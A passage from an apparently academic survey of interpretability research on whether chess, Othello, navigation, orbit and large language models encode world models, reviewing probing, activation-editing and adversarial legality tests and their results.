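| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses are weak evidence on their own, because almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, although Karvonen ruled out gross damage by ensuring that more than 98 per cent of moves stayed legal. The gains are stronger evidence, particularly after a random opening, where the larger network's score rose by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves resemble those of weak players, so the network then predicts weak moves. The skill probe's output is consistent with this, since it classed 99.4 per cent of games with random openings as low-skill.

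No weak player made those random moves, though. The encoded state may be an estimate of the players' rating, which would be mistaken here, or it may just register how good the moves have been so far, which would be correct. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The frog's response to flies and bees raises the same difficulty.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) supports the idea that a network can play badly without losing the information it needs to play well. It examines Maia-2, a transformer that receives a board and a rating and predicts what a person with that rating would play. Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. When they retrained only the final layer,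 which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. So at low ratings Maia-2 encodes much information that has little effect on its choice of move. As with the one-layer Othello network, premise (1) can hold where premise (2) is doubtful.

### Games built to provoke illegal moves

Average accuracy on ordinary games can hide serious failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such failures in 24 chess transformers. They called a network sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a network is unsound.

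To find counterexamples, they had a program play White against the network. The program always plays legally, but it isn't trying to win. For each of its legal moves, it checks how much probability the network would give to its most probable illegal reply, and it plays the move for which this is highest. If s is the game so far, W(s) the set of legal next moves and M(b | s) the probability the network gives to move b, the program chooses

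a* = argmax over a in W(s) of [ max over b not in W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

where sa is the game after move a. The attack succeeds if the network's top prediction is ever illegal, which includes declaring the game over when it isn't.

Each network had 86 million parameters. Some learned from random games, others from games between people or engines, including the Lichess games that Karvonen used. Half of the networks learned to predict the next item in the game record, and the other half learned to assign equal probability to every legal option. Half of each group was also trained jointly with a linear probe that predicted the board state.

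None of the 24 networks was sound. The program made the next-item network trained on 10 million random games fail in 97.2 per cent of games, although the same network made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. In about half of these failures the network wrongly ended the game, but most networks failed mainly by making illegal moves. The next-item network trained on Lichess games seemed more robust, failing in about 39 per cent of games. Its failure rate rose to 86.4 per cent when Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 60 random moves instead of an opening from the training data. The network had apparently done well partly because its own sensible moves kept the games similar to those it was trained on. Another 24 networks with the newer LLaMA design were even less sound.

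Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, also found that testing on games between people misses failures that appear in random legal games. Their networks learned to output the exact board after each move, so they are not sequence-prediction networks in the sense used here, but they had the same trouble with unfamiliar games.

### Whether the decoded boards affect the predictions

An unsound network may still use a board state, just as people who can see the board sometimes make illegal moves, for instance by overlooking a check. Many of the networks' errors were similar attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, perhaps because it was blocked or because the king was in check. The adversary provoked more of these errors than the weaker attacks did. They could come from a faulty board state or from a faulty grasp of the rules.

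Balogh and Jelasity have more direct evidence, and they conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their networks. Their second attack picks the moves that make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the predictions depended on the decoded board, confusing the probe should have produced many illegal moves. Against the next-item network trained on Lichess games, the attack produced an illegal move in only about 6 per cent of games, compared with 10.7 per cent for random play. Those illegal moves were usually illegal on the decoded board too, so a wrong board couldn't explain them.

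They also calculated how small changes to the activations would affect the probe's error and the network's prediction error. The directions that affected one error were almost at right angles to those that affected the other. Finally, training a network to report the board state made its probe nearly perfect but hardly changed how often the adversary succeeded.

This result need not contradict Karvonen's, because the two studies examined different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. After that layer, a transformer just converts its activations into probabilities, so it can no longer use a board to work out legal moves. Karvonen's edits worked well in the middle layers but had almost no effect in the last one, and Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A board that guides predictions from the middle layers could leave a trace that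 is still readable in the last layer but no longer affects the predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes the related point that a transformer may build and use a world model across several layers, so controlling it may take edits to more than one.

The choice of labels may also matter. Balogh and Jelasity probed for white and black pieces, while Karvonen probed for "mine" and "yours". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on earlier chess networks succeeded only with "mine" and "yours" labels. Balogh and Jelasity's colour probes were fairly accurate, at 97 per cent of squares for the Lichess network, so its activations must carry some information about colour, but the network needn't use a colour-based encoding to choose moves.

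Balogh and Jelasity's evidence from long games is also weaker than it looks. Many of the networks became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, and Balogh and Jelasity take this to suggest that the networks don't use an abstract board state. But these networks learn a separate code for each place in the sequence and had no training on the codes for later places, so they could fail there even if they had tracked the board well until then. Some of the LLaMA networks, which encode place in the sequence differently, kept making legal moves past that point.

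The failure of the attack on the probe is harder to explain away, since one might expect a game that confuses the last layer's board to confuse the middle layers' board too. Repeating Karvonen's edits in the middle layers of these 24 networks would test this. Until someone does, premise (2) has good support for Karvonen's networks and is undecided for Balogh and Jelasity's. Even for Karvonen's networks, the premise means only that the board state is one cause of the moves.

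### Look-ahead in Leela

The transformer in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, receives the current board as input, so it has no hidden board to discover. It is trained to match the moves preferred by a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked instead for internal states that encode future moves. They switched off the engine's external search and gave the network about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not.

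Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could replace one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move should land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers cut the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. A simple probe also identified that square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, and of alternative lines of play. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

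Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers favour the winning move but the final output is a different, usually quieter, move. The look-ahead states were present and still affected the odds of the right move, but later layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

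## Linear encodings of space and time in language models

A network trained on chess or Othello has only one small domain to encode, whereas language models learn from text about almost everything. If language models also encode some of what that text describes, the argument against anti-representationalism doesn't rest on board games alone. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this by trying to extract a literal map of the world from language models.

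### Probing for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark used existing models, although some accounts wrongly say that they trained the models for the study. They probed three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the Pythia family. None had gone through the later rounds of training that produce chatbots. They fed each model the names of places, people, works and events, usually with no other text, and recorded the activations at the last word fragment of each name. They then fitted a linear probe at every layer:

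coordinates ≈ W · activation

For the smallest Llama-2 model, the activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. W holds one row of weights for latitude and one for longitude, or a single row when the target is a date. The fitting procedure chooses the W that minimises

Σ ‖coordinates − W · activation‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error over the names used for fitting. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. Gurnee and Tegmark tested each probe on names they had left out of the fitting, and scored it by

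R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's estimate and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives the scores at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each Llama-2 model.

| Names | Number | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
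| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and the Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models, probably because they were trained on about seven times as much text. Nonlinear probes raised the best score for places worldwide only from 0.911 to 0.926. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

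A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing on the 7-billion-parameter model. On a large subset of the places, the probe's R² was about 0.89, yet half of its estimates were off by more than 758 kilometres. When the places are spread over the whole globe, a probe can achieve a high R² by putting each one in roughly the right country.

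### Held-out regions and single neurons

The importance of countries also raises doubt about whether the map comes from the model. Suppose the model encodes only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could still produce a decent map by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude and longitude. The geography would then come from the coordinates used to fit the probe, not from the model.

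Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves and tested for it by fitting the probe without any places from one country at a time. They measured error as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. For New York, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433 when a whole borough was left out, which is not much better than chance. Leaving out a century of historical figures made little difference, with errors of 0.115 and 0.119.

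The probes tended to put countries left out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a spatial encoding, because a model that encoded continents as well as countries could produce the same pattern. A probe fitted without data from France can still put Paris in Europe if the activations encode that it is European.

Barenholtz therefore left whole continents out of the data used to fit the probe. The probe for the 7-billion-parameter model then did worse than guessing the average location, with R² at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a very hard test, since a probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate across an ocean, and the model's coordinates might bend in ways that a linear probe cannot follow. But the result still counts against a single linear coordinate system covering every continent.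 When Barenholtz left out blocks of death years, R² was 0.19, so the encoding of time seems to generalize a little better.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found several whose activity tracked location or date for different kinds of names. One neuron's activity in the 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The probe guided the search, but it couldn't have created the correlation, because the neuron's weights come entirely from training on text.

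### What word statistics already contain

The main objection to reading these results as evidence of a spatial model is that texts mention nearby places together. Lyon is mentioned alongside Paris more often than alongside Osaka, and texts about French places refer to many of the same institutions, foods and rivers. Location might therefore be recoverable from simple word co-occurrence statistics.

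Researchers recovered geographic information from text long before they probed large language models. As Barenholtz recounts, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrence in 2009. Gupta and colleagues (2015) and Konkol and colleagues (2017) predicted coordinates from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than static embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that this earlier work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they did not test static embeddings on their own much larger lists.

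Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why a linear probe can find a map in such statistics. They start from a score for how strongly two words are associated, which is approximately

M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the words themselves. The score is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that for a set of years or places, the score depends only on the distance between them:

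M_ij = C(|x_i − x_j|)

where x is a word's position in time or space. The association between "1850" and "1860" would then be as strong as that between "1950" and "1960". For evenly spaced words, Karkada and colleagues prove that embeddings fitted to such scores are made of waves. Each number in a word's embedding goes up and down smoothly with the word's position, and the slowest waves are the largest. A slow wave gives a rough idea of position by itself, and a weighted sum of several waves gives a better one. A linear probe computes exactly this kind of sum.

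The predicted patterns appear both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about which months appear near each other, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August."

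Barenholtz measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result simple embeddings can reproduce, using the same names, the same kind of probe and the same split into training and test data. The simplest embeddings represent a name by averaging the vectors of its words, so they cannot distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the embeddings on names that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

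| Encoding | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one entry per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
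| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For years of death, the best static embedding does about as well as Llama-2. For places, its R² matches Pythia's but its typical error is twice as large, so Barenholtz's description of it as matching Pythia is only partly true. The comparison also favors the static embedding in one respect, because its input specifies which London is meant, while a language model has to infer that from the name.

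Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's remaining advantage lies in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A method that is told each place's country and guesses the average location for that country gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the probes. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's estimates and the true latitudes is only 0.35. Word associations are well suited to this coarse sorting. The words whose embeddings are closest to those of eastern places include British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places are closer to the names of American universities.

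But Llama-2's activations contain more spatial information within countries than that correlation suggests. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear method could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation for latitude rose to 0.55. It was still 0.46 after he also removed what static embeddings could predict. The original probe presumably missed these finer differences because getting the country right reduces the total error much more. Gurnee and Tegmark's score of 0.864 for places in the United States also suggests that the activations contain information within countries, since knowing the country doesn't help there, although knowing the state would. Barenholtz did not repeat that test with static embeddings.

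Colour is a useful comparison because researchers have looked for its structure without fitting a probe. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the similarities among the activations with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB, a standard system of colour coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, with a modest but statistically significant match. The models learned from text alone, but through tasks such as filling in missing words, so they are not sequence-prediction networks in the sense used here.

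Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, made a similar comparison for the locations of countries in GPT-Neo, which does predict the next word. They used a rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average was about 0.2, so when one country is nearer than another to a third, its activations are also more similar to the third's about 60 per cent of the time. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't fit a probe to the coordinates, so the geography can't come from a probe. But it measures similarity in every respect at once, and two countries may have similar activations because both are rich or both play cricket. The arrangement of colours, like the map of places, could come from word statistics, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that it does.

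### Why the origin of an encoding does not settle its use

Someone who had never been to Toronto could draw a map of it from other people's descriptions of which streets meet. Relying on words would not make the map less useful to a driver. Similarly, the fact that a network's encoding of place comes from word statistics does not show that the network doesn't use it.

Karkada and colleagues' own explanation gives this reply some support. In their account, the months form a circle because the seasons affect how people use many different words. The statistics therefore carry information about the seasons, which the network learns. They also stress that models use such structure, citing work in which language models do arithmetic with circular encodings. Whether an encoding learned this way is about places or only about words for places is a separate question about content.

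The objection does make an accurate probe weaker evidence here than in Othello, because the static embedding for "Paris", a fixed list of numbers, already contains its rough location. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* similarly argues that when the data already contain a linear model of something, finding one inside a network is weak evidence about what the network has learned. Barenholtz does not claim that language models have no internal model of the world. Premise (2) depends on evidence from interventions, which Barenholtz accepts that static embeddings cannot address.

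### Changing an encoded place

Chen and colleagues edited the location encoded in GPT-Neo much as Li and colleagues had edited the encoded Othello board. They gave the model a prompt such as "Tokyo is located in the country of" and changed the activations for the city's name in the twelfth layer. They used a probe to make these changes in small steps, moving the encoded location either closer to the true one or further from it. They then checked the model's next word.

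When Chen and colleagues moved the encoding closer to the truth, the share of correct answers rose by only 0.0018. When they moved it away, accuracy fell almost to zero. They consider this evidence that the model uses the encoding, and suggest that the gain was small because the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. However, moving the encoding away from the truth did not aim at any particular wrong value. After 80 steps the activations may have been unlike anything the model normally produces, and almost any change that large might ruin its answers. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random changes in this experiment.

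A related experiment, in which a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, did include random changes for comparison. Random changes had no effect, while edits towards the true location improved accuracy. Another edit was meant to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. This is the closest counterpart to flipping an Othello disc, but it tested an added classifier, not the model's own prediction of the next word.

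Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single neurons in Llama-2. The model got worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in" when they switched off one neuron that responds to location, and worse at predicting geographers' climate codes when they switched off another. These errors are consistent with the neurons helping with geography, but they don't show that the model uses anything like coordinates, because switching off a neuron that represents "European" could have the same effect.

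The results for layouts described in a prompt are more mixed. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Just before the model gave a one-word answer about where the object was, they added a direction for a different spatial relation. The answer changed as intended in 74.3 per cent of 600 trials, with success rates of 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left", 62 per cent for "in front" and 5 per cent for "behind". Because the edit came so late, it may have made the word for the new relation more likely without moving the cup in any internal layout. A better test would ask about something that follows from the new layout, such as where the table now is relative to the cup.

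Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models use spatial information without combining it into a single map. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted a model's answers towards the altered layout. But the best probes reached an R² of only about 0.4, and different spatial tasks mostly relied on different internal features. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether models could work out relationships that a text leaves unstated. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could, mostly by storing links between pairs of items and combining them when needed, rather than by placing every item in one coordinate system. Changing a small set of internal states implanted "false memories" that altered the models' answers in predictable ways, so the models do use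 the relations they encode.

### Changing an encoded date

Edits to dates have worked better. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a person's year of birth. As they pushed the activations further along this direction, the model gave the birth year of Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, as 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Damage to the activations alone would not produce steadily later dates. Heinzerling and Inui found similar directions for several other numerical properties in every model they tested.

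Gurnee and Tegmark got a comparable result by controlling a single neuron whose activation tracks release dates. They gave Llama-2 the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. But when they switched the neuron off, many of the predictions that worsened most were the first words of song and album titles, which suggests that the neuron does more than track dates.

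*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a larger test that edited the encoded release dates of 1,400 songs, films and books, targeting every year from 1950 to 2020. The edits could influence the dates the model gave, but how well they worked depended heavily on the target year and the layer.

It is also uncertain what some of these states encode. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined how models choose a tense after openings such as "In 1850, there" or "In 3200, there". Copying part of the activations from one prompt to the other should change the tense if that part encodes the year. In early layers, the tense still changed more than 90 per cent of the time when the copied activations came from a four-digit number that wasn't a date. The model uses the state to choose a tense, but in those layers it may encode a number rather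 than a time.

### Comparison with the board games

Premise (1) holds for language models in a weaker form than for Othello-GPT. Their activations contain the rough location of tens of thousands of places and the rough dates of many people and works. But simple methods explain much more of a probe's success than they do for Othello-GPT. Garg's formula, which gave 92 per cent for the Othello probe, allows a rough comparison if R² replaces accuracy. The Llama-2 probe closes about half the gap for places and a tenth or less for years of death when the simple method uses Wikipedia2Vec's article entries. If the simple method instead averages the vectors of the words in each name, the probe closes about 70 per cent of the gap for places and 50 per cent for years of death.

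The two cases also differ in what the network has to do. Othello-GPT has to track a board that changes with every move. Because Paris has a fixed location, a language model could store it with the city's other associations and retrieve it whenever the name comes up.

Premise (2) has good support for dates, because edits make models state earlier or later years as intended, but much weaker support for places. The difference may come from the training data rather than the subject matter. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined a network trained only on random routes through Manhattan, where every item in a sequence is a movement through the city. Shifting the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination made the network choose the right final move in at least one test scene for 99.3 per cent of the intersections tested. This standard is lenient because it requires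 only one success per intersection, but Chen and colleagues' edit to Tokyo did not meet it.

The Othello experiments were convincing largely because a single edit had many predictable consequences. Geography allows similar tests. If a model relied on an encoded location for Tokyo, a single edit moving that location to Argentina should change the model's answers about the nearest large cities, the time of day and the month when winter begins. None of the experiments on places described here checked for these combined changes.

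## When a decodable state counts as a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" both for a board state that a probe can read from a network and for an inner simulation that a system can run to plan ahead. The second standard is much more demanding, and evidence that a network meets the first is not evidence that it meets the second. How much Othello-GPT's decoded board supports the case against anti-representationalism therefore depends partly on which standard it meets.

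### Three strengths of the term

On the weakest definition, a world model is a structure-preserving state that guides behaviour. Millière and Buckner take this definition from Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023). A state preserves structure if relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it models, as crossing lines on a map mirror crossing streets. It guides behaviour if the system's success depends on that match.

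Yildirim and Paul distinguish knowledge that draws on a world model from "instrumental knowledge", which is only the ability to do tasks well. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. A system that consulted a model of how objects balance should not have been affected by the change in wording.

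Yildirim and Paul count Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting the next item can produce a world model, but they doubt that the result carries over to ordinary language. Othello is a small domain that the training games cover densely. Each square also has its own symbol, and few other things that people write about divide so clearly into parts with their own symbols.

A stronger definition also requires global coherence, meaning that the model respects the constraints of the whole domain and treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state. Most of the dispute concerns this standard, and Othello-GPT can be tested against it.

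The strongest definition requires a model that the system can run offline to try out possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. Othello-GPT would gain little from it, because its training games consist of random legal moves. The chess network Leela comes closer because it looks ahead, but it is not a sequence-prediction network.

### Ruling out trivial cases

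Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the weakest definition a formal version in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, f₁ the part of the network up to the layer under study, and g a probe. The layer contains a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of w. In Othello, w is a game in progress, α writes down its moves, f₁ computes the activations, and φ(w) is the list of 64 squares with their contents. Both g and φ have to be simple, for the same reason that probes usually are. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

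This definition still admits trivial cases, so they add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Maps decoded from language models are hard to interpret under this condition, because word statistics already contain rough geography. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to encode sentiment, so finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising.

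A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, and holding that neuron at a high value made the network generate favourable text. The neuron did not determine which words the network generated, so it was causal without being causally *complete*. Finally, a world model is *local* if these relations hold only for some inputs. Li and colleagues think this is the most we can expect of general-purpose systems.

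The board state decoded from Othello-GPT meets the first three conditions reasonably well. No simple function of the move list gives the flips, and the legal moves do not determine the board, because different boards can allow the same moves. Editing the network's internal board state changes its predictions. But this board state is not causally complete, since the network also uses shortcuts, especially late in the game. Li and colleagues accept that a world model combined with such heuristics explains only part of the network's behaviour.

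A network can meet their definition and still behave incoherently. Even if a probe reads the same board after two different histories, the rest of the activations may differ, and the difference may affect later layers. Accurate behaviour is also not enough to establish a world model. A look-up table could give the right continuation for every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game.

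### Many local rules

A person replaying a game of Othello applies the same flipping rule everywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to work out much of the board differently. As *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* recounts, Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that many of its units follow rules tied to particular squares. One unit in the second layer has roughly this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

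The rule is a reasonable guess. If the opponent's latest move, on the left edge, trapped discs along the fourth row, those discs now belong to the opponent. But the move might have trapped discs along a diagonal instead, in which case the rule gives the wrong result and other units have to outweigh it.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested how common such rules are by fitting a small decision tree to each unit, with at most four successive questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, where many units respond to patterns that make a move legal, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced units that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those units.

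They also switched off only the units associated with one pattern that makes a given move legal. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The units therefore do what their rules describe, but other mechanisms often compensate for their loss.

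Millière and Buckner conclude that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than one concise and consistent procedure. That may go too far, since more than half of the units in the sixth layer did not fit a compact rule. The study also cites Maar (2025), who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not work by local rules.

### Same position, different histories

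Individually unreliable rules might add up to incoherent behaviour, but experiments are needed to show whether they do. Counting illegal moves is a poor test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full, and any column with space is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. The boards differ in how soon each column will fill up, but this difference shows only in longer sequences of moves.

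Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their method relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. For any two states in the smallest system of states that fits a set of rules, the rules allow at least one continuation from one state but not from the other. This suggests two tests.

The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. In Othello, with White starting on D4 and E5, the openings F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3 produce the same board, so the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first history, giving every step a probability above 1 per cent. The pair failed if the network rejected any of them after the second history.

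The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. A continuation is distinguishing if it is allowed after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of distinguishing continuations that the network's output also marks as distinguishing. Precision is the share of continuations marked as distinguishing that actually are.

They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to three transformers they trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route had a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random routes.

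| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only the championship network failed in this study, though Millière and Buckner cite the study as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a coherent model of the board. Nearly all the probing and editing experiments use the synthetic version, which came close to a perfect score. Its test positions were boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Most must therefore have come from the opening, but the continuations ran to the end of the game. The experimenters also tested it with "detours", in which they replaced some of its moves with other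 legal ones. Even with half of its moves replaced at random, 99 per cent of its games remained legal throughout.

Garg adds a little more evidence for the same view. Transcripts do not mark when a player has to pass, so only the position shows that the same player moves again. After a pass, the network still predicted a legal move 98.67 per cent of the time. Local rules can evidently produce coherent behaviour across most of the game.

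The championship network's score of zero on compression may make it look less coherent than it is. It learned to predict what strong players do, so it may give a legal but foolish move a probability below 1 per cent. Two histories that reach the same board can also give different evidence about who is playing, as they do for the chess networks that track skill, and a good predictor should then treat them differently. But neither explanation can account for the detour results, in which only 5 per cent of the network's games stayed legal when the experimenters replaced 10 per cent of its moves at random.

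The taxi networks are the clearest case of good performance without coherence. Nearly all of their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, but random detours at 1 per cent of its turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random routes was much more robust, and 97 per cent of its routes were still valid when detours replaced half its turns. The compression score compares this network's predictions after two histories that led to the same place. Its predictions for the next turn always matched, but in half of the cases its predictions for some longer continuation differed.

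Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions. Their algorithm kept to the real streets wherever it could, but it still had to add streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. The network's mistakes were therefore not just random slips in reporting a correct map. But the researchers inferred the map from the network's directions, not its activations, and the network may not contain any single map, right or wrong.

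Language models of the time showed the same gap. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the sets alike in only 21 per cent of cases.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without acquiring the law that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already encoded the masses and distances that determine the force, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this task.

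The predicted forces were inaccurate. An algorithm that searches for a formula to fit data found a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems, one of which made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the same procedure started from the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traces the failure to the way the network received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, and each interval began training with a random code unrelated to those of its neighbors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe of the codes reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, the network could not calculate a force that depends on them.

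Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Transformers that could attend to a long stretch of the past predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. Those that could attend only to the immediate past came to represent forces, as Newton's theory does.

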